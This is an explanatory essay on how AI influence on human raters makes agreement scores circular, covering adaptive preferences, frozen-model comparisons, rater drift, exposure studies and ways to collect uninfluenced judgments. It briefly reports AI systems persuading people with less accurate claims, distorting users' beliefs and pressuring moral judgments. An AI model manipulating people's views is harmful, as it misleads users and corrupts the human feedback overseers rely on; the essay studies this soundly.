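Endorsement is hard to interpret because the influence may have shaped it too. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes but wishes that she did. On reflection she endorses obedience, though her upbringing taught her to. Colburn therefore adds a condition of independence, which fails when an influence works only while it stays hidden. If a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, viewers who then want ice cream may think they simply like the taste. Once they know about the adverts,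 they must either find a reason of their own or see the desire as an unwanted craving.

The autocomplete experiments are a difficult case for this condition. Warning people about the bias did not prevent their attitudes from shifting, so the influence may not have depended on secrecy. It could still have undermined their independence, because Colburn says only that hidden influence is enough to do so, which leaves open whether other kinds can.

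People also have preferences about how they acquire their views. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these "preference-change preferences". Someone might be happy to acquire a taste for opera by going to concerts but object to acquiring it from an app designed to keep them scrolling. Franklin and colleagues add that even the usual ideal of calm, well-informed reflection depends on such preferences, since some people feel their real preferences emerge in more emotional moments.

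### A corrected factual error

Suppose a rater believes that glass is a very slow liquid, because old windows are often thicker at the bottom. A chatbot explains that old glassmaking produced uneven panes and that glass does not flow noticeably at room temperature. The rater now accepts an answer they would have marked wrong last year.

Physics provides an outside criterion. The rater can follow the explanation and look up the evidence, and would almost certainly endorse the change. The old label was wrong, and keeping it to preserve independence would make the evaluation worse. In the dots experiment, people's estimates improved after they worked with an accurate algorithm, which is learning in the same sense.

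If the rater believed the chatbot without checking, a confident false explanation might have persuaded them just as well. The most persuasive models in the British experiments tended to make less accurate claims. The correction is true, but the rater's unchecked agreement doesn't show that it is. An evaluator should compare the model's answer with the physics directly. That way, there is no need to decide whether the rater's belief is contaminated.

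### A changed taste in prose

Suppose a reader who used to enjoy long, digressive essays comes to prefer the short, orderly paragraphs that chatbots write after using one for two years. Researchers can measure whether such paragraphs are easier to understand, but not whether they are better to read. The reader may have good reasons for the change, such as valuing clarity more than before, or may simply have become used to the style. Had the chatbot written more ornate prose, the reader might well have come to prefer that instead.

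Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation by whether a change in preference reverses when circumstances do. He considers a farm labourer who does not want to move to the city but would prefer it after living there. If the old preference came back when the labourer returned to the countryside, the labourer had merely adapted to each place. If the labourer still preferred the city, learning is the more likely explanation. Similarly, the reader could spend a few months with older essays and see which style they then prefer. Elster warns that the test is imperfect, since an addiction can also be hard to reverse. Some of AI's persuasive effect lasts a month, which is ambiguous for the same reason.

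One could try to give everyone experience of both styles and rely on their informed preferences. But Elster thinks that people brought up in the countryside every other year would make better-informed choices about where to live and have less character of their own. Similarly, a reader who developed their taste by sampling every style equally might have no strong taste.

Nobody is in a position to tell readers that their new taste is mistaken. A company that wants to please today's readers should use today's taste as its standard, whatever caused it. But the company makes a mistake if it also cites those readers' ratings as evidence that its model has learned to write better. If the model has not changed and readers have grown used to it, the ratings measure how familiar its writing has become.

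### A changed moral verdict

A moral verdict often rests partly on facts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the area is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species. An ecologist could correct that false belief. Or the person might know about the species but be pressured, without noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection. The paper calls this an inauthentic value judgment, and no survey of the forest could show that it is wrong.

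A person can respond to reasons on a moral question even when there is no answer key. In a dispute about housing, for example, an AI might mention the families who need it. If the person can explain why that matters and what would change their mind again, their move toward the AI's judgment looks like ordinary moral learning. It doesn't look like learning if they can only repeat the AI's conclusion.

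The question about the opposite view is more worrying here than in the glass example. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested could move moral judgments in either direction, so being persuaded by it was no sign that the new judgment was better. A skilled lawyer can also argue either side. Some clients will still end up with the right view, but a client's agreement with the lawyer is very weak evidence of who is right.

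Endorsement right after the conversation is also weak evidence. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received approving ratings more often than average. Some users who sent personal messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and felt that the words were not their own. A better test would be to ask people again after a few weeks, once they have heard the best case for the other side.

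Restoring the earlier verdict by default isn't neutral either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when someone's values change, rather than their knowledge of the facts, the new preferences may be no more or less rational than the old ones. They would instead judge an AI by standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For example, a standard for a general-purpose assistant might require it to give the strongest objections to its own moral advice. Evaluators could check that without deciding whether the forest should be cleared. Such a standard would not help a researcher trying to predict the population's moral views, because the predictions have to be checked against those views.

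### A generation raised with AI advice

The first three cases involve someone who held a different view before using AI. A person who has asked chatbots for advice since childhood has no such earlier view. Evaluators could use older people's judgments instead, but that would treat every moral difference between generations as an effect of AI. They could also look for young people who grew up without chatbots, but such people would probably differ in religion, income or schooling too.

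Factual judgments can still be checked against outside criteria, so the glass example works as before. The other questions become harder to answer for taste and morals. These young people may respond readily to reasons, but AI may have taught them what a good reason looks like. They would probably endorse their upbringing, as Friedman's obedient wife did hers. If the AI had given different advice, many of them would hold different values.

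Much of this is true of any upbringing. Children absorb their parents' values, and Sharma and colleagues regard deference to parents as appropriate. It would be odd to call a view contaminated just because it came from a chatbot rather than a relative. The variety of influences may matter more. Families and teachers disagree with one another, so most children meet people who doubt what they learned at home. If a few similar models gave most of the advice, a whole generation could make the same mistake with nobody nearby to notice it.

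Judging AI by agreed standards for its role is more promising than trying to reconstruct what people would have thought without it. But the people who negotiate those standards will eventually have grown up with AI too. Their agreement will mean more if some communities still form their views without AI and have a real say in the standards.

### Two questions in one score

An agreement score conflates two questions: whether a model matches what people now think, and whether it would have matched them without changing their views. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about preference satisfaction, which alone can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want. Separating the questions takes two scores, as in this invented example.

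| | Agreement with people's current judgments | Agreement with the judgments they would have made without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 83% |
| Model B | 84% | 70% |
| Model C | 70% | 78% |

Someone who sees only the first column would rank A and B equal and C last. That may be the right ranking for a company serving existing users, because A and B suit those users equally well. But B is likely to do much worse with people who have never used it. C matches unexposed judgments better than B does, but its agreement with its own users fell because they reacted against it.

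The 14-point gap for model B shows how much people changed, not whether they were right to. Suppose an outside criterion shows that five of those points came from people correcting factual errors. B was right on those items, so its score should rise from 70% to 75%. The other nine points may be changes of taste or moral outlook, for which the evaluator has no neutral way to decide which set of judgments should count. Reporting both scores lets readers see how much B's result depends on that choice.

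## Telling human drift apart from model improvement

An evaluator can begin to separate circular agreement from real improvement by keeping old models and old human judgments and comparing them with new ones.

### Old and new models, old and new judgments

Suppose a developer had people label a set of comments two years ago and now has people label the same comments again. The developer scores the new model and a frozen copy of the old one against each set of labels.

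| | Old human judgments | New human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 78% |
| New model | 73% | 82% |

A typical progress report would compare the old model's original 70% with the new model's current 82% and announce a gain of 12 points. The other two cells show where the gain came from:

- from the model: 73 − 70 = 3 points
- from the people: 78 − 70 = 8 points
- from their combination: 12 − 3 − 8 = 1 point

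The last point arises because the new model beats the old one by 4 points on the new judgments but only 3 on the old ones. This could happen if the developer trained the new model on recent human feedback, so that it fits current opinion slightly better. There is no right way to assign that point to the model or the people, so it is best to report it separately.

The developer can use a saved copy of the old model's answers instead of keeping the old model running, because the items are the same both times. Most of the cost is paying people to label the items again.

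If the new model trained on the old labels, its 73% is too high and some of its 3 points are leakage. Sampling error matters too. Suppose people's labels changed on 16 of every 100 items, 12 toward the old model's answer and 4 away from it. With 500 items, the 8-point rise would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points, and the 1-point combination could easily be chance.

### Frozen-model tests so far

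No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have both filled in all four cells for an AI evaluation and compared raters by exposure, though several have done part of this.

The largest study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad. It covers 1,260,967 votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% for the whole period. In the 14 pairs with enough votes both early and late, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

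People's judgments changed here, but not toward the models. Visitors became harder to please, perhaps because newer models had raised their expectations, so frozen models looked worse over time. A change in who voted cannot fully explain this, because individual voters also became harsher. It is harder to rule out that the prompts became more difficult, since visitors wrote new ones each time. Adjusting for the prompts' language, length, subject and difficulty lowered the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.57 points, but the data did not include the prompts themselves.

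Comparisons between models were more stable. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Asking which of two answers is better may therefore avoid the effect of rising expectations. But it would not protect against drift toward one model's style, because people who had come to prefer that style would choose it in a comparison.

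Chen and colleagues also removed most of the change. For each frozen model, they estimated the monthly shift from votes on other models and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This worked because voters had become harsher on nearly all the models. If people had instead drifted toward ChatGPT's answers, the subtraction would have removed only the part of ChatGPT's gain that the other models shared.

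Agreement with a fixed model can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models with three waves of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions that appeared in all three. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the most recent wave best. Most of that wave's interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots cannot explain the closer match. People's views had changed for other reasons, and the models had probably learned from recent text and feedback. The comparison may exaggerate the trend because it covered only countries that the models represented relatively well, apparently as measured against the latest wave.

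The 8 points in the example could have a similar cause. The second round might have attracted younger raters, or the developer might have rewritten the instructions to define toxicity more clearly. If the model already followed that definition, clearer instructions would bring raters closer to the model without any influence from AI.

Agreement also does not always rise. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with surveys of computer security staff from 2017 to 2025. Agreement was low throughout and showed no consistent trend, although later respondents could have used chatbots. The researchers asked the models to answer as staff would have in each year, so this was not a pure frozen-model test. Many questions were also about tools and staffing, so respondents were reporting facts about their workplace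 and had less room to adopt a chatbot's view.

### Re-scoring old items

Exam organisations have a similar problem when they reuse an essay question. If the average score goes up, students may be writing better essays or raters may have become more lenient. To find out which, they use trend scoring, which Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) describe in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Raters from the later round rescore a sample of essays from the earlier one. The essays are the same, so a consistent difference in scores points to a change in the raters or in how they apply the scoring rules.

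Skipping this step can lead to large errors. Liao et al., in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, studied how to make scores on two versions of a test comparable by using questions that appear in both. When those questions included written answers and nobody re-scored the old answers, the adjustment had a large error. One re-scorer gave similar results to two, which matters when the labelling budget is small.

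AI evaluators can also give old items to new raters, but they need to choose the items carefully. Suppose the first raters called 100 of 1,000 comments toxic. New raters with the same standard would also call 100 of them toxic, but only 70 would be the same comments, because people are inconsistent. To save money, the evaluator has the new raters score just 50 comments with the old label "toxic" and 50 without it. They will call about 35 of the first group and two of the second toxic, a total of 37, where the old raters called 50 toxic. People will seem to have become more tolerant even though their standard hasn't changed.

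Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that this kind of selection can distort percent agreement and tests of whether scores have gone up or down. Weighting the sample back to its original mix corrects the estimate, though the usual significance tests may still be wrong. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend another method, which requires a second set of scores from the original round. Among items with the same first score, researchers compare the new scores with the second scores, which show how much raters differed before any drift could occur. An evaluator who wants to use this method later therefore needs at least two people to label each item from the start.

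Evaluators can also hide a few old items, called anchor items, in every new round of labelling. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in language-technology papers, included 80 hidden repeats for each of two annotators. One annotator repeated their original label on 61 of the 80 items and the other on 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and neither direction was significantly more common, so the changes looked more like ordinary inconsistency than drift.

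In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether an AI system had improved. They asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and used the first ratings to adjust how the system selected ideas for the second. Each researcher also rated one human-written idea, the anchor item, which stayed the same in both rounds. The average rating of the AI-generated ideas rose by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the average rating of the anchor rose by 0.44. When they subtracted each researcher's change on the anchor, the AI system's gain became a loss of 0.16.

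Zhang, Wang and Chen conclude that the apparent gain disappears once drift is taken into account. The evidence is too weak to establish this, because the rise for the unchanged idea could be chance (its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01), and the interval for the corrected result, −0.77 to 0.45, includes a real improvement larger than the original 0.29. The design is sound, but one anchor item per person is too few, because the correction can then add more noise than the bias it removes.

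Rater drift can be very small in a well-run exam. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research published in 2019, before chatbots were common. Essay raters had become slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed students' results by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. But exam raters usually have detailed scoring rules, and people judging whether a joke is rude would probably vary more.

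### Comparing people by exposure

Anchor items and re-scoring can show that people's judgments have changed, but finding out why requires a record of their exposure to the model. Suppose the people in the original example all used the model regularly between the two rounds, and the developer also collected labels from people who had not used it.

| Frozen model's agreement with | Old judgments | New judgments | Change |
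|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed between rounds | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| People not exposed | 70% | 72% | +2 |

The unexposed group's 2 points reflect whatever affected everyone, such as new instructions or a public debate about online abuse. Subtracting them from the exposed group's 8 points leaves 6 linked to exposure. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The result is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without exposure, though they don't have to start at the same level.

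That condition may not hold, because people choose whether to use AI. Chatbot users tend to be younger, and younger people's views of what is insulting may be changing faster anyway. If the exposed group would have risen by 5 points without the model, exposure accounts for 3 points rather than 6. Evaluators can look for this problem in older data. If agreement with the two groups rose and fell together before either had used chatbots, it is more plausible that this pattern would have continued without chatbots. Comparing people of similar age and education also helps. Neither check accounts for unmeasured differences, such as an openness to new ideas that leads some people both to try chatbots and to change their minds.

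Exposure is also hard to measure. In the five-day chatbot study, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI, then repeated the analysis taking their answers into account. The adjustment moved only four of 71 estimates across a threshold of statistical significance in either direction. A question like this is easy to add to any labelling task, but frequency of use is a crude measure of relevant exposure. It would be better to ask which models people use and for what.

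Influence can also spread to people who don't use AI, because they read articles that journalists wrote with AI help and talk to colleagues who use chatbots. If the unexposed group's 2 points came from such contact, the model's full effect on users was 8 points, and the subtraction wrongly removed a quarter of it. If everyone had absorbed the same influence, the two groups would show no difference even though both had drifted. Second-hand influence in the same direction therefore makes the estimate too low, while self-selection can make it too low or too high.

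Random assignment would solve the selection problem. Chen and colleagues propose showing people either stronger or weaker AI and then having everyone rate the same saved pairs of answers, with a delayed follow-up. The browser-extension experiment that Qiu and colleagues suggested could also check whether people's own labels move toward a model's saved answers. Such an experiment could run for weeks or months, but it couldn't easily reproduce years of use, and participants would still encounter AI outside it.

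### Checking changes against known answers

If the comparison by exposure shows convincingly that a model has influenced people, an outside criterion can show whether the influence corrected their mistakes or added new ones, at least on items with known answers.

Suppose people and the frozen model initially agree on 140 of 200 yes/no questions (70%). Of the 60 disputed questions, the model is right on 40 and wrong on 20. People later adopt the model's answer on 16 of the 60, which raises agreement to 78%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

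| | Disputed at first | Adopted, if people learn | Adopted, if people defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 40 | 15 | 11 |
| Model wrong | 20 | 1 | 5 |

An agreement score would be the same in both cases. Checking answers against the outside criterion shows that people who learn mostly reject the model's mistakes, whereas people who defer accept about a quarter of its answers, right or wrong. If people got 70% of the questions right at first, learning raises their accuracy to 77%. Deferring also raises it, to 73%, because the model is right more often than not in these disputes. An evaluator who looked only at people's accuracy could therefore mistake deference for learning. Measuring how often people adopt the model's wrong answers distinguishes the two more clearly.

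Exam organisations already use items with known scores to check their raters. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* describes "validity responses", which experts have scored in advance. An AI evaluator could do the same, as long as the model had not influenced the experts.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, allows a rough version of this check. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 questions from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, then measured how similar users' answers were to the model's. When ChatGPT came out, average similarity rose by 0.018 among people who had previously mostly asked questions but barely changed among those who had mostly answered them.

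People who ask questions can mark an answer as accepted, usually because it solved their problem. The share of accepted answers fell immediately by 2 percentage points in the group whose answers had become more like GPT-3.5's, and rose by about 2 in the other group. Greater similarity to the model therefore went along with less success, which a score based on similarity alone would not have shown.

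The sudden jump looks more like people pasting in ChatGPT's answers than gradual drift. Acceptance is also an imperfect criterion, because it depends on one person, who may trust an established contributor more. Some of the occasional answerers in the first group also stopped contributing, so the earlier and later answers came partly from different people.

Without even a rough criterion of this kind, an evaluator can't tell whether the 6 points linked to exposure made people's judgments better or worse. If people accepted a quarter of a model's factual mistakes, the evaluator might suspect that they also defer to it on taste. Rejecting the mistakes would be weaker evidence that they don't, because someone who checks a chatbot's facts carefully may still absorb its idea of good prose without noticing.

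## How to collect human judgments the model has not influenced

An evaluator can use six designs to collect human judgments that a model has influenced little or not at all. Each design blocks some of the three routes of influence but introduces a bias or some other drawback.

| Design | Blocks anchoring | Blocks carry-over | Blocks AI-written answers | Main cost or bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments from before late 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Out of date, and possibly in training data |
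| Answers locked in before any AI output | Yes, for the current item | No | No | Raters get no help with hard tasks |
| Supervised or in-person sessions | Yes | No | Yes | Expensive, with small local samples |
| People with little AI exposure | No | Mostly | Partly | Unlike the rest of the population |
| Random assignment to a period without AI | If people comply | Partly | If people comply | People refuse or drop out |
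| Permanent shielded group | For one system | For one system | No | Some people go without a useful tool |

Only the archived judgments block all three routes, and nobody can collect any more of them.

### Judgments from before late 2022

The evaluator scores the model against labels, ratings or survey answers that people gave before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The judgments themselves must predate the release, even if the items being judged are older. Labels that people gave last year to comments from 2019 could still reflect a model's influence.

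*Reasoning-Aware AIGC Detection via Alignment and Reinforcement* (2026), a paper on detecting AI writing, applies the same cutoff to texts. It uses human texts from ten domains, all published before November 2022. Labels need more checking than texts because a dataset's publication date may differ from the date it was labelled, and later versions may include corrections.

Old judgments become less suitable as language and opinion change. Suppose people's views of 6 out of 100 archived comments have changed since 2021 for reasons unrelated to AI. A model that matches people's current views on all six loses six points. The archive also has no judgments about events, slang or products that appeared later, including chatbots.

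Leakage into training data pushes the score the other way. The two errors can cancel out, so a plausible score doesn't show that either is absent. Comparing public items with items from the same project that the owners never released can help detect leakage. If a model matches 85% of the public labels and 79% of the private ones, leakage is a likely reason for the gap, since ageing should affect both sets about equally.

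### Answers locked in before any AI output

In this design, the rater submits an answer and the software saves it before the rater can see an AI system's answer. The evaluator uses the rater's first answer as the reference judgment, even if the rater later changes their mind.

In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on whether AI agents protect people's private information, annotators judged each item before seeing any AI output about it. They compared two possible actions by an agent, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the better one and explained why. The interface then showed them an AI-generated comparison of the two actions. But each annotator judged six items in a row, so the AI's comparison of one item could affect how they judged the next. Holding back all AI output until the end of the job would prevent this.

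An answer revised after seeing a model's output can't replace the person's first answer, because the model may have influenced it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then gave a final estimate after seeing an AI's. With the expert's first estimate held constant, an AI estimate ten points higher was associated with a final estimate 4.4 points higher. The effect occurred whether the AI's advice would have improved the expert's estimate or made it worse, and it was stronger under time pressure.

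*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested whether recording a first answer affects accuracy. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis in two sessions 28 days apart, one without AI and one with a deliberately imperfect AI. In the AI session, students answered before they saw the AI's verdict. Those first answers matched the original labels 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI, so the extra step seems harmless. Seeing the AI's answers to earlier images had no visible effect on accuracy either, although students' errors could have shifted toward the AI's without changing the total.

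After seeing the AI's answers, students reading 50 X-rays corrected 184 wrong answers and abandoned 59 right ones, which raised their agreement with the answer key by 4.9 percentage points. But the answer key came from the same public collection as the AI's training labels. A radiologist and two trainees therefore graded the X-rays again without seeing the original labels, the AI's answers or one another's grades. After discussing their disagreements, they classed 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate. The AI had raised students' agreement with the original labels by 7.7 points on those images, compared with 2.5 points on the other 27. Much of its apparent benefit therefore came from moving students toward the original labels on images the panel considered indeterminate.

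The panel's grades were not clearly better than the old ones. Its members' independent grades agreed only slightly, with a kappa of 0.18, and the members may have been more inclined to see disease than the original readers. Keeping a model away from raters removes one source of error, but the evaluator still has to show that the raters are reliable.

Dietz also raises a concern about reliability in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*. Dietz agrees that grading first removes anchoring, but argues that it leaves people without support on complex tasks. Someone who must score a long answer with one number, using a complicated list of criteria, can easily overlook something or read the criteria differently from another rater. Dietz also cites work by Shankar and colleagues on "criteria drift", in which people refine their standards as they grade, partly in response to the outputs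 they see. This can occur without any AI influence, so a change in raters' standards during a job is not in itself evidence of drift toward the model.

Dietz's solution is to have people decide which pieces of information a good answer to each request must contain, and have a language model check which answers contain them. For a question about the side effects of a painkiller, an assessor might list stomach bleeding, and the model would look for it in hundreds of answers. This avoids showing people a verdict before they form their own, but it works better for assessing factual completeness than tone or tact. Part of the circularity also returns if the model under test does the checking.

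Evaluators can also support raters without using AI. They can split a hard question into several simple ones, provide reference books, and give everyone a practice batch. To limit criteria drift, they can finalize the instructions after the practice batch and have raters rate their earliest items again at the end.

### Supervised and in-person sessions

Raters in this design work in a room or on a monitored video call, using devices without access to AI. This excludes AI-written answers more reliably than trying to detect them afterwards does, and it prevents raters from consulting a chatbot before they decide. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend considering laboratory or supervised online sessions when a study depends on genuinely human answers and other precautions seem too weak.

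Researchers who supervise participants can also see why they answer as they do. Baltay and colleagues gave their students a short reasoning test, and the average score was 1.1 out of 6. They concluded that many students had not understood the format, because they had seen students hesitate and heard them comment on the questions, which an online form would not have recorded.

Blocking chatbots is not enough if raters can use the web, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Evaluators can provide saved pages or reference books instead. If someone watches the raters work, evaluators should expect different answers to sensitive questions, because some people will be less willing to state an unpopular opinion.

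Supervision does not prevent carry-over. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes how to test whether AI helps people do laboratory work, requires direct observation of participants but assumes that most such studies will recruit college students who already know AI systems well. A small in-house team, which one researcher in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred, may be even more exposed. People who rate the same model's outputs every week see a lot of its style and standards, and staff at an AI company probably use its products all day.

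### People with little AI exposure

An evaluator can instead recruit people who seldom or never use chatbots. About half of US adults told Pew that they do not use them, so such people are still easy to find. Recruiting them removes most of the influence of personal chatbot use, but not second-hand influence. Evaluators do not yet seem to have built a set of reference judgments from such people alone, though many surveys already include the questions needed to identify them.

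Non-users tend to be older, and they probably also differ in income, the kind of work they do, and how they feel about technology and change. They are therefore not a random half of the population.

Reweighting can correct for differences between the sample and the target population that the evaluator has measured. Suppose 55% of the target population is under 50, but only 40 of the 100 non-users in the sample are. Each younger person then gets a weight of 55/40 = 1.375, and each older person gets a weight of 45/60 = 0.75.

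| Age group | Non-users in sample | Share of population | Weight | Model's agreement with non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40 | 55% | 1.375 | 76% |
| 50 and over | 60 | 45% | 0.75 | 66% |

Without weights, the model's agreement is 0.40 × 76 + 0.60 × 66 = 70%. With weights, it is 0.55 × 76 + 0.45 × 66 = 71.5%. Weighting slightly reduces precision, because the 100 people provide about as much information as 91 equally weighted ones. The loss grows quickly when the evaluator also weights by income, education and region.

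Reweighting cannot correct for differences between users and non-users of the same age. Suppose the model would have matched 80% of younger users' judgments and 70% of older users' had they never used a chatbot, four points more than for non-users in each age group. Without exposure, it would then have matched about 73.3% of judgments across the whole population, users and non-users combined. The reweighted estimate is still 71.5%, and an evaluator cannot detect the gap from the non-users' answers. Subtracting 71.5% from the current score would overstate the effect of exposure by nearly two points. Reweighting also fails if a group has no non-users left, as may soon be true of young programmers.

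Treating the human answers least like the model's as the unexposed ones risks biasing the data toward answers that differ from the model's. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked people to state the moral of a story and compared their answers with those of language models. Out of concern about circularity, it replaced about 12% of the human answers because they closely resembled AI-generated morals. The paper acknowledges that this may have introduced such a bias.

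Selecting people by their answers can distort an agreement score. Suppose a model matches 70 of 100 answers that no model has influenced. If the evaluator replaces 12 of the matching answers with new ones that match at the same 70% rate, agreement falls to about 66%. Evaluators should therefore select people by their history of AI use, before looking at their answers.

### A period without AI

To avoid comparing users with non-users, the evaluator recruits regular users, randomly assigns some of them to stop using AI for a time, and then has everyone judge the same items. If those assigned to stop comply, the break prevents anchoring and AI-written answers during the study and lets some of the carry-over from earlier use fade.

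In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Having both groups give up AI is useful because everyone agrees to the same kind of request. The two-week group became less lonely and spent more time with other people. Participants described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

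That result also makes the design harder to interpret. If people's judgments changed over the two weeks, the cause could be less contact with AI or more exposure to the opinions of friends and colleagues. An evaluator can ask participants whom they consulted, but cannot take away a chatbot without changing other parts of their lives.

People who have just lost AI help may also work differently from people who never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people. In one trial, some participants had help from GPT-5 on 12 fraction problems while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had lost the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 73% and skipped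 11%. In a larger trial with better controls, the gap in problems solved was smaller, at 71% compared with 77%.

A rater who puts in less effort will agree less with any sensible model. The evaluator could mistake this lower agreement for drift wearing off, and so overstate AI's influence. A few items with known answers can show whether the group without AI became careless.

A two-week break from AI is also too short to undo the influence of years of use. If that influence faded steadily at about the rate found in the British persuasion experiments, more than 60% of it would remain after 14 days. If AI use had raised agreement by six points, agreement would then fall by only about two points during the break.

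### Why METR's comparison failed

The most serious difficulty with a period without AI is that people may refuse to work without it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described this problem in a February report on how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source programmers (METR, 2026). Programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. In its first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer).

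METR began a second study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By then, more programmers were unwilling to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. One completed none of the tasks for which METR prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

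| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR concluded that these estimates probably understate how much AI speeds programmers up, because the missing people and tasks were those AI was expected to help most. Someone who expects a task to take two hours with AI and 20 without has a strong reason to leave it out of the study, which then never records the 18 hours saved.

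A study of judgments would face a similar problem, but the direction of the bias depends on when people leave. Suppose half the participants are heavy users, who agree with the model 80% of the time, and half are light users, who agree 72% of the time. Two weeks without AI would lower agreement by four points among heavy users and one point among light users, so the true average effect is a drop of 2.5 points.

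If all the heavy users refuse to join the study, only light users remain in both groups, and the estimate is one point. If they join but quit when assigned to give up AI, the group without AI has only light users, at 71%, while the comparison group still has both kinds, at an average of 76%. The estimate is then five points, twice the true effect. In this example, refusal before assignment leads to an underestimate of AI's influence, and dropout afterwards leads to an overestimate.

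METR's proposed changes include shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and tasks that the researchers choose. In judgment studies, the evaluator already chooses the items, so raters cannot hold back the ones they would rather do with AI. METR also considered assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from picking tasks, but would probably make even more of them refuse to take part.

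### A permanent shielded group

An organisation can withhold a tool from a randomly chosen group from the start, so that it doesn't have to ask people to give up something they already rely on. Medical researchers have worked out how large such a group should be, because risk scores have a related problem. Suppose doctors use a score to find pregnant women at high risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and give them aspirin, which prevents some cases. If researchers later update the score with data from these women, the features that marked them as high risk will look safer than they are.

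Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose keeping some patients out of the scoring system, treating them according to ordinary good practice, and updating the score from their data alone. Shielded patients lose the benefit of the score, but if there are too few of them, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone else. The total harm is:

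total harm = n × h + (N − n) × r(n)

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number shielded, h is the average harm to a shielded patient, and r(n) is the average harm to a patient whose doctor uses a score built from n shielded patients. As n grows, the score improves and r(n) falls, but more and more slowly.

In an invented example with 100,000 patients, the disease rate is 24 cases per 1,000 among patients without a score. The rate would be 20 per 1,000 with a perfect score, and 20 + 2,000/n per 1,000 with a score based on n patients.

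| Patients shielded | Cases among them | Cases among everyone else | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 2,178 | 2,202 |
| 7,000 | 168 | 1,887 | 2,055 |
| 20,000 | 480 | 1,608 | 2,088 |

The best size for the shielded group is about 7,000 patients. Shielding far too few leads to 147 extra cases, compared with only 33 for shielding almost three times too many. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise erring on the large side. When a score's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does here, the best size grows with the square root of the population. A population four times as large therefore needs a shielded group only about twice as large.

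They applied the method to a real pre-eclampsia score using published figures and synthetic data, without withholding the score from any real patients. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for the group without the score was 10,271, or 2.6% of the total (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A more flexible method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases was almost the same (8,164 compared with 8,172).

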